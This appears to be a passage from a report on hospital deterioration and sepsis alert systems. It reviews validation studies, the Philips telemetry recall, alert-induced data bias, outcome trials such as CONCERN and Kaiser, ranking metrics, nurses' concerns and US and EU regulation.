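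*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. An alert could have made the most difference for patients with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given them antibiotics in time, and the model flagged 183 of these patients, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

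In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues used about 77,000 stays at the same university to examine how much of the model's remaining ability depended on what clinicians had already done. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. By then, many doctors had already ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, which suggests they suspected an infection. For predictions made before that order, the model did no better than guessing.

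Both studies tested the first version of the model, which used antibiotic orders as an input. Epic overhauled it in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the new version relies less on those orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic recommends training it on each hospital's own patients. The old figures shouldn't count against this version. But its data can still reflect doctors' suspicions, because a doctor who suspects sepsis also orders blood tests and asks for more frequent measurements. A hospital would have to repeat the 2024 test to learn whether the new version flags patients before its doctors suspect sepsis.

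### The message never arrives

A system can measure and recognise a dangerous event but fail to pass it on for review. Philips runs a US service for outpatients who wear a heart monitor at home. Software receives their heart recordings, and a technician reviews possible problems and reports them to the doctor who ordered the monitoring. From July 2022 to July 2024, the software failed to send some events to a technician, according to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*. They included ventricular tachycardia, pauses in the heartbeat and failures of electrical conduction between the heart's chambers. Some were serious enough that the service should have notified the doctor, but it didn't.

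The FDA put the recall in its most serious class and had received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the fault. These reports don't prove that an earlier message would have prevented the harm. The notice also doesn't give the number of events the software failed to route, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. The service isn't meant for patients with potentially life-threatening heart rhythms who need monitoring in hospital.

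The recall happened because someone had left one analysis step switched off, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). The record lists 41,282 customers and classes the cause as "use error", while Philips calls it a software configuration issue and says the service now works normally. The sensors and rhythm detection could have been working perfectly while that step was off.

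The fault could last for two years because a doctor who received no report would reasonably assume that the patient's heart was beating normally. ACC's *FDA Update* (2025) reported that Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024 and that the FDA announced the correction on 13 January 2025. Doctors then had to log in to a website and choose which patients' recordings Philips should process again. If reprocessing revealed an urgent event, Philips would include it in a summary report on the website rather than notify the practice through the usual channels. An abnormal rhythm from July 2022 could therefore take about two and a half years to reach a doctor.

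Hospital staff can miss alerts for small reasons. According to an FDA recall record, Philips' Care Assist phone app didn't play custom ringtones when an iPhone's screen was locked with a passcode. Software may also be designed to withhold alerts that look like repeats.

Testing each component separately would miss a disabled step between two of them. A monitoring service could instead send a simulated dangerous heart rhythm through the whole system every day and check that it reaches a person, or compare the number of events that arrive with the number that technicians review. Either check would probably have exposed the Philips fault within days.

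### How a successful alert spoils the data

When an alert does arrive and a clinician acts on it, the treatment changes the outcome that the system would use to judge the alert. Take the hypothetical unit with 100 deteriorations in 1,000 patient-days, 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, and suppose that treatment now prevents a share *e* of the flagged deteriorations. The hospital's records will then show:

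precision = 80 × (1 − *e*) / 170

recall = 80 × (1 − *e*) / (80 × (1 − *e*) + 20)

| Share of flagged deteriorations prevented | Recorded precision | Recorded recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 80% |
| Half | 24% | 67% |
| 90% | 5% | 29% |

The alerts find deteriorating patients equally well in every row, but they look worse as they help save more patients. An administrator who saw only the bottom row might turn the software off.

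This measurement error becomes dangerous when the model is retrained. Suppose 47% of patients with a warning pattern deteriorate without early treatment, and treating flagged patients prevents half of those deteriorations. The recorded rate falls to 24%. A model retrained on these records estimates their risk at 24%, and if its alert threshold is 30%, it stops flagging them. Staff no longer treat them early, and their risk returns to 47%. The next retraining may restore the alerts, but in the meantime patients have deteriorated without a warning.

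If the recorded outcome is something clinicians do, such as a transfer to intensive care, precision can be overstated instead. Suppose that treatment prevents nothing, but doctors respond to the alerts by transferring 20 of the 90 patients who would have been fine on the ward. Those 20 alerts will count as correct, and precision will rise from 47% to 59%. A similar thing can happen with a sepsis model if the definition of sepsis depends on doctors ordering antibiotics or blood cultures, since an alert can prompt both.

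An alert can also prompt more measurements, such as hourly checks by a nurse or blood tests ordered by a doctor. A model that treats frequent measurement as a sign of danger will then raise the patient's score, partly in response to its own alert. Patients it did not flag at the start don't get these extra measurements, so their scores fall further below those of the patients it flagged.

A hospital can limit these effects by recording every alert and what staff did about it, so that whoever retrains the model can separate patients whose care changed from the rest. But these records don't show what would have happened to the treated patients without the alert. To estimate that, the hospital needs comparable patients whose scores it recorded but didn't show to staff, for example from a silent period before the system went live. Those data go out of date as patients and treatments change, and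 once doctors trust the alerts, hiding them again is harder to justify.

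## Does prioritised alerting improve outcomes, and how should it be tested?

Once staff act on alerts, a hospital's own records can't show whether the alerts helped. Researchers have to compare patients whose staff received alerts with similar patients whose staff didn't, ideally forming the two groups at random. Few large studies have done so. The most encouraging is a trial of CONCERN, the warning system that uses nurses' charting patterns.

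### CONCERN: ranking patients by their nurses' concern

CONCERN calculates a new risk score every hour and shows it to the whole care team. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the model uses signs of closer surveillance, such as how often and at what times nurses assess a patient. Repeated visits to a patient at night may therefore raise the score before any vital sign is abnormal.

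Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the system in 74 hospital units in two US health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. They randomised whole units, because a nurse who saw scores for half of her patients might start to treat the other half differently. This design, called a cluster-randomised trial, has a cost. Patients in the same unit share staff and habits, so each extra patient adds less information than an independent one would:

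effective sample = number of patients / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of patients per unit, and *ρ* measures how alike patients in the same unit are. With about 811 admissions per unit and an invented *ρ* of 0.005, the 60,000 admissions carry as much information as about 12,000 independent ones.

NEJM Clinician reports that in-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 admissions. In the trial's original 2025 paper, the adjusted risk of death was about 36% lower with CONCERN, and the adjusted risk of unanticipated transfer to intensive care was about 25% higher. A 2026 correction revised the reduction in length of stay to about 4%.

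Transfers rose in the CONCERN trial, although its protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists unanticipated transfers among the negative outcomes that the system should reduce. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) cite CONCERN as an example of how an increase may mean that staff recognised deterioration earlier, which can benefit patients. The increase may also mean that high scores made doctors nervous. Counting how many of the extra patients needed a ventilator or drugs to support their blood pressure soon after the transfer would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

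Either way, the extra patients need intensive care beds, and if the unit is full, each additional transfer delays another patient's. In an enthusiastic commentary on the trial, Liu advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before they adopt such a system.

A reduction in deaths of more than a third is a remarkably large effect for an on-screen score, so another group of hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on that figure.

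### Kaiser Permanente's staged rollout

Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer and hospital operator, built a much larger response around its alerts. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied the programme's rollout to 19 northern California hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019.

A logistic regression model calculated each ward patient's risk of death on the ward or unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It updated the risk every hour and raised an alert when it reached 8%. Ward staff didn't see the score. A specially trained nurse working remotely checked the record, then contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. The doctor could start a rescue plan, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse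 then checked that the hospital team followed the procedure. Rapid response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients.

The hospitals started using the system at different times, so Escobar and colleagues could compare those using it with those still waiting. In the waiting hospitals, they worked out afterwards which patients would have triggered an alert.

| | Alerts in use | Alerts not yet in use |
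|---|---|---|
| Admissions that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

The unadjusted risk of death was 23% lower with the alerts. After adjustment for illness, age, hospital and the trend over time, it was 16% lower (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate an absolute reduction of 3.8 percentage points among patients who triggered an alert. About 8% of eligible patients triggered one, which gives 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible admissions. Their headline figure of 520 deaths avoided a year is harder to reproduce, because 3.0 per 1,000 of the roughly 153,000 annual admissions they cite is about 460.

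They also checked whether attention to flagged patients had harmed other patients. Among 504,889 admissions without an alert, mortality didn't rise, but patients went home very slightly later.

The comparison has weak points. Only the first three hospitals started in a random order, and practical convenience determined the order of the other 16. The first five hospitals supplied about two-thirds of the admissions with working alerts, while the last supplied 71 of them. Crude mortality fell in all 19 hospitals after the programme started. A useful programme would produce that fall, but so would any steady improvement in care that the adjustment failed to capture.

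Escobar and colleagues couldn't identify what had changed at the bedside, since vital-sign measurements, treatments and resuscitation decisions showed no clinically significant differences between the groups. They accept that a broad change in hospital culture might explain the lower mortality. At the chosen threshold, the model identified only 49% of deteriorations, which also limits what it could have achieved by itself.

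A stepped-wedge trial can remove some of these doubts by randomly choosing the order in which all its hospitals or wards start using the system. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the protocol for such a trial. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a Korean medical AI company.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

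Many hospitals use the model that came with their record software instead of building their own. The Epic Deterioration Index estimates the risk of death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team, and The Hospitalist describes it as the most frequently used system of its kind. In the earlier comparison of six warning scores, it was less accurate (AUC 0.808) than the National Early Warning Score (0.831) and eCARTv5 (0.895). Two studies nevertheless link it to better outcomes.

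*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used the alert threshold itself to create a fair comparison. A patient who scores just above the threshold is nearly as ill as one who scores just below it, but only the first triggers an alert. If their outcomes differ sharply, the alert is the likeliest reason:

effect = rate of events just above the threshold − rate just below it

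This method is called regression discontinuity. The hospital's alerts prompted nurses and doctors on four general medical units to follow a shared procedure. The main analysis included 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted over 22 months. For patients at the threshold, the alert reduced the risk of an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect might be very large or very small. The estimate also applies only to patients near the threshold, and a patient far above it may be so obviously ill that an alert adds nothing.

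An escalation meant a cardiac arrest, a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. An alert that brings the patient's own doctor to the bedside may make that call unnecessary, so part of the improvement could be a change in who responded rather than in how the patient fared.

Nahass, Hanna and colleagues studied the same index in 11 New Jersey hospitals, where it was meant to increase calls to the response team. The software recalculated scores every 15 minutes and notified the team directly when a patient reached the highest risk category. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes three colours of alert, with red for scores of 60 or more. The hospital group chose these colours after a validation phase in which it had to correct for oversensitivity.

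According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. Mortality fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% after it, and the share of stays with a response team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care didn't increase significantly.

The unadjusted odds of death fell by 24%. After risk adjustment they fell by 18%, so measured differences between the earlier and later patients account for about a quarter of the unadjusted fall. Unmeasured differences may account for more. For example, if 1,000 patients reach the high-risk category in a year and 231 of them die, mortality in that category is 23.1%. If the next year is the same, except that nurses take vital signs more often and pick up brief abnormalities in another 271 patients, of whom 2% die, mortality falls to 18.6% although nobody's outcome has changed. The published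 figures don't show that this happened, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule it out, and adjustment is limited by the data recorded.

A comparison group from the same period helps separate the effect of alerts from other changes. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes such a comparison for CHARTwatch, a Canadian warning system that gave risk information to charge nurses and bedside nurses. Researchers compared 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 in specialist units that had no alerts. Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% in general medicine and from 2.1% to 1.9% in the specialist units. The fall was 0.3 percentage points larger in general medicine, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the specialist units, the full fall of 0.5 points would have been attributed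 to CHARTwatch.

This problem is common in studies of older scores. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* pooled studies of scores that nurses add up by hand and found low-certainty evidence that the scores reduce deaths. The apparent benefit came from uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons. The cluster-randomised trial and the controlled non-randomised studies showed no improvement.

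### Studies that found no benefit

Escobar and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. Kollef and colleagues randomised patients to have their alerts shown or withheld, and found shorter hospital stays when alerts were shown. Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, which frontline nurses had largely ignored.

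A newer trial, *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026), covered 10,422 inpatient visits to an 85-bed heart ward. For beds in the intervention group, a screen showed how each patient's estimated risk was changing. Staff received training but decided for themselves whether and how to respond to a rising risk estimate.

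The display made no difference to the main outcome, the number of hours without a death, cardiac arrest, emergency operation, emergency intubation or emergency transfer to intensive care. The model's risk estimates were informative, since patients with a large spike in risk stayed in hospital twice as long as the others (6.8 days against 3.4). But clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with a display, and they tended to move sicker patients into them, evidently because they thought the display was useful. Keim-Malpass and colleagues removed patients from the analysis when they were moved, which weakened the randomisation and made it harder to tell whether the display helped.

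Yin and colleagues combined the results of 28 randomised trials in September 2026. Only nine tested digital surveillance largely by itself and outside intensive care. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means fewer events than with standard care, and the brackets give the range that probably contains the true value.

| Type of surveillance | Odds ratio for death | Odds ratio for transfer to intensive care |
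|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Prediction models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

These ranges are too wide to show that surveillance doesn't work. The range for the effect of fixed rules on deaths runs from a reduction of nearly two-thirds to more than a doubling. For continuous monitoring, the trials whose mortality results could be combined directly had 927 patients, about 11% of the 8,262 needed for a firm answer. No trial had compared one type of surveillance with another.

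The main analysis also excludes the two strongest positive results, CONCERN's because the trial mixed ordinary wards with intensive care and didn't report them separately, and Kaiser's because its rollout wasn't a randomised trial. Readers will be too pessimistic if they see only the pooled figures and too optimistic if they see only these two results.

### Do learned scores help only the sickest patients?

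*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a Danish study in The Lancet Digital Health. The researchers used records of 2,080,765 encounters at 15 hospitals to compare the National Early Warning Score with a machine-learning model that also had laboratory results and medical history. They measured how many more deaths within 24 hours the model correctly identified than the score did.

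| Patients | Extra deaths identified per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|
| All | At most 1.9 |
| Low risk (early warning score 0–4) | 0.9 |
| High risk (early warning score 7 or more) | 78.1 |

Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable. The figures support this less clearly than they seem to. The gain per patient is tiny in the low-risk group, but that group is so much larger that the total gain could be similar in both groups. For example, if 950,000 of a million patients were low risk and 10,000 were high risk, the model would identify about 86 extra deaths in the low-risk group and 78 in the high-risk group.

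The extra identifications may also matter more there. Under NEWS2, a patient with a score of 7 already gets an emergency assessment, so a second warning may change little. A score of 2 doesn't trigger one, even if the patient will die within a day. But the hospital must score 950,000 people to find those 86, and the false alerts could easily take more nursing time than it can spare. The study used old records, so it can't show whether staff could have saved any of these patients.

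The practical advice for low-risk wards may be sounder. Leaving blood pressure and temperature out of the score lost only 0.1 identifications per 10,000 low-risk patients, but 60.2 per 10,000 high-risk patients. A hospital might be able to take fewer measurements from patients who are clearly well, provided it still notices when they deteriorate.

### Why these studies seldom test the ranking

Hospitals that adopt an alert usually change several other things at the same time.

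| Study | Design | Who received the warning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Cluster-randomised trial | The whole care team | Lower |
| Keim-Malpass and colleagues | Cluster-randomised trial, weakened by bed moves | Staff who looked at the display | No clear change in the combined outcome |
| Escobar and colleagues | Staged rollout | A remote nurse, then the response team | Lower |
| *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention* | Regression discontinuity | Ward nurses and doctors | Not part of the main outcome |
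| Nahass and colleagues | Before and after | The response team | Lower |

The Kaiser programme added remote nurses, dedicated response nurses, training and palliative care. The New Jersey hospitals trained their staff and automated calls to the response team, and one of the study's senior researchers says the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". But CONCERN had the best result of all, and it showed a score to the care team much as the heart ward's display did, so these studies don't establish that a score works only with a response team behind it. CONCERN may have done better than the heart ward's display because it used nurses' concern, because it covered a different kind of patient, or by chance.

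A simple calculation shows why a study of deaths can't isolate the ranking:

deaths avoided = deteriorations × recall × share not already noticed × share answered in time × share saved by earlier treatment

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. The system flags 50% of them, and staff hadn't already noticed 40% of those flagged. A clinician reaches 70% of this unnoticed group in time, and earlier treatment saves 10% of the patients reached. This would avoid 0.42 deaths per 1,000 patients. A better model that flagged 60% of deteriorating patients would raise the figure to 0.50. Keeping the old model but adding enough nurses to reach 90% in time would raise it to 0.54. A trial that measures only deaths can't show which of these factors caused a change.

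All five studies also concern which patient needs attention, and none tests which of a patient's values should appear at the top of the screen. A hospital could test this by keeping alerts and staffing the same and randomising units to two different orders of values, but the effect on deaths would probably be small. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 2.0% to 1.9%, a trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group, and several times more if it randomised whole units. Researchers therefore need to measure outcomes that the order of values affects more directly.

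### Tests of the ranking itself

**Recall among the top few items.** The simplest measure is how many of the values that matter appear in the first *k* places:

recall at *k* = important values in the first *k* places / all important values

A panel of doctors first has to decide which values were important, judging each by whether it ought to have changed the patient's care rather than by how often doctors look it up. Knowing what happened later helps the panel but also makes early signs look more obvious than they were, so it is worth having a second panel judge the same cases without knowing the outcome.

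Average recall can hide how often a display leaves out part of an important combination. Suppose that 200 snapshots of patients' records contain 300 important values, and the top three places include 240 of them, so recall is 80%. If the 60 missing values are spread across 60 snapshots, the display is complete for 70% of snapshots, but if they fall in only 30, it is complete for 85%. Completeness is the better measure for the man with the suspected bowel leak, because his lactate and heart rate meant more together than apart.

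**Harm-weighted omissions.** Recall counts every missing value equally. A hospital can instead add up the harm that clinicians could have averted by looking at the values left off the screen. The earlier invented estimates for that patient were 20 serious harms averted per 1,000 such patients for the lactate, 6 for the heart rate and 5 for the potassium. If the screen has room for only one:

| Value shown | Recall | Avertable harms omitted per 1,000 patients |
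|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 33% | 11 |
| Heart rate | 33% | 25 |
| Potassium | 33% | 26 |

The three displays have identical recall, but two of them omit more than twice as much avertable harm as the other. The weights are uncertain, so the test should repeat the calculation with other plausible weights and should not count a ranking as better if it performs better with only one committee's weights.

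**Alerts per detected event** measures the work a system creates, but it means little without recall, because a system that waited until patients were obviously dying might need barely one alert per event. A comparison between two systems should also include the extra alerts for each additional event found, as in the ICUGuardian replay.

A hospital can then choose a threshold that produces no more alerts than its staff can handle. Kaiser's model produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 350 patients would have to answer ten a day. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, propose setting the cutoff according to staff workload. Several of them work for AITRICS, a medical AI company. The approach is realistic, but a hospital with too few nurses would set a high threshold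 and miss more deteriorating patients, so it should publish how much recall it has lost.

Before anyone sees an alert, the system can run silently on live data for months while researchers record what it would have done. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that Duke's deterioration model ran this way throughout 2024 and went live in May 2025.

Silent running avoids the timing problem in the ICUGuardian replay, because a live system can use a laboratory result only once it is available. The alerts also can't change treatment, so the outcomes remain a fair test of the predictions. But silent running is ethically difficult, because the system may flag a patient whose condition clinicians haven't noticed. The hospital should decide in advance which alerts are serious enough to pass on, and leave the patients who triggered them out of the measurement.

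The same technique can provide a comparison group after launch. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units, in which staff received real-time alerts for only one of two groups. The study wasn't randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Clinicians can't report an alert they never received, so someone has to audit a sample of the items the system withheld or ranked low. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen items and find no dangerous omission, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 items, that limit is 1%, so a hospital that withholds 500 alerts a day could be missing up to five important ones daily.

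A random sample is an inefficient way to find rare disasters. It is better to also review every unexpected death, cardiac arrest and emergency transfer, and reconstruct what the screen showed over the preceding day. This requires the system to save the display as the clinician saw it, including the order and colours, but most logs record only the values.

An experiment must include wrong highlights to measure how much harm they do. In a simulation, clinicians would review invented patients in one of three versions: without highlights, with the important value highlighted, or with a less important value deliberately highlighted instead. Comparing the three versions would give the gain from a correct highlight and the loss from a wrong one. Putting these into the earlier formula would show how often a highlight must be right to be worth having.

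The participants must not know which cases contain a wrong highlight, and some cases should contain no danger at all, or people will keep searching until they find one. This experiment needs fewer participants than a trial that measures deaths. If a wrong highlight lowered the share of clinicians who notice the important value from 67% to 45%, as the highway display did for pilots, about 76 clinicians per version would be enough to detect the drop. However, clinicians in a simulation know they are being watched and have no other patients waiting, so the drop on a real ward could be larger.

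### What nurses object to, and how hospitals reply

Nurses' most concrete complaint is the number of alerts, which frustrated clinicians in the study by Bedoya and colleagues. To address this, Kaiser had a remote nurse check the alerts before any reached ward staff. The New Jersey group also decided to notify the response team rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

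Having remote nurses assess alerts first spares the bedside nurse some interruptions but doesn't remove the work. Kaiser could spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals couldn't afford the same arrangement. The remote nurse has also never seen the patient. A bedside nurse may know that the patient has just walked back from the bathroom, which would explain his fast breathing.

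Some nurses object that software is displacing their judgement. In April 2024, members of the California Nurses Association protested outside Kaiser's San Francisco hospital against what they called untested AI. Kaiser replied that its technology supports nurses. Its 2020 study is a fair answer to that criticism for the deterioration alerts, but it doesn't cover all of the company's other AI tools.

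CONCERN's score depends on what nurses do, and Rossetti, one of its designers, describes it as a way to make nurses' expert instincts visible to the rest of the team. But if more frequent charting raises a patient's score, a sick patient may look safe when the nurse is too busy to chart, and managers may burden nurses with more charting to keep the model working. A hospital that adopts CONCERN should check its recall separately on understaffed shifts.

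### What the rules require

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software. Urgent alerts fit this review condition badly, because a nurse with two minutes to act has no time to check a model's reasoning. A bedside monitor that detects dangerous heart rhythms is a device in any case. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these legally binding conditions, though the guidance itself isn't binding.

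The Joint Commission's requirements cover how a hospital manages its alarms. The rule on written authority over alarm settings makes someone answerable for a dangerous limit, but it doesn't set a minimum recall for a warning score or specify how to order the values on a screen.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to addressing misleading salience. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent conformity assessment. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output correctly, and being able to disregard or override it. The act specifically mentions automation bias. Hospitals that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must generally keep any system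 logs they control for at least six months.

Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties would begin on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028, so a hospital writing a contract should check which date the amended law contains. The hospital can already ask the supplier for the results of a test with deliberately wrong highlights, which would show whether its doctors and nurses can override the system when it highlights the wrong value.
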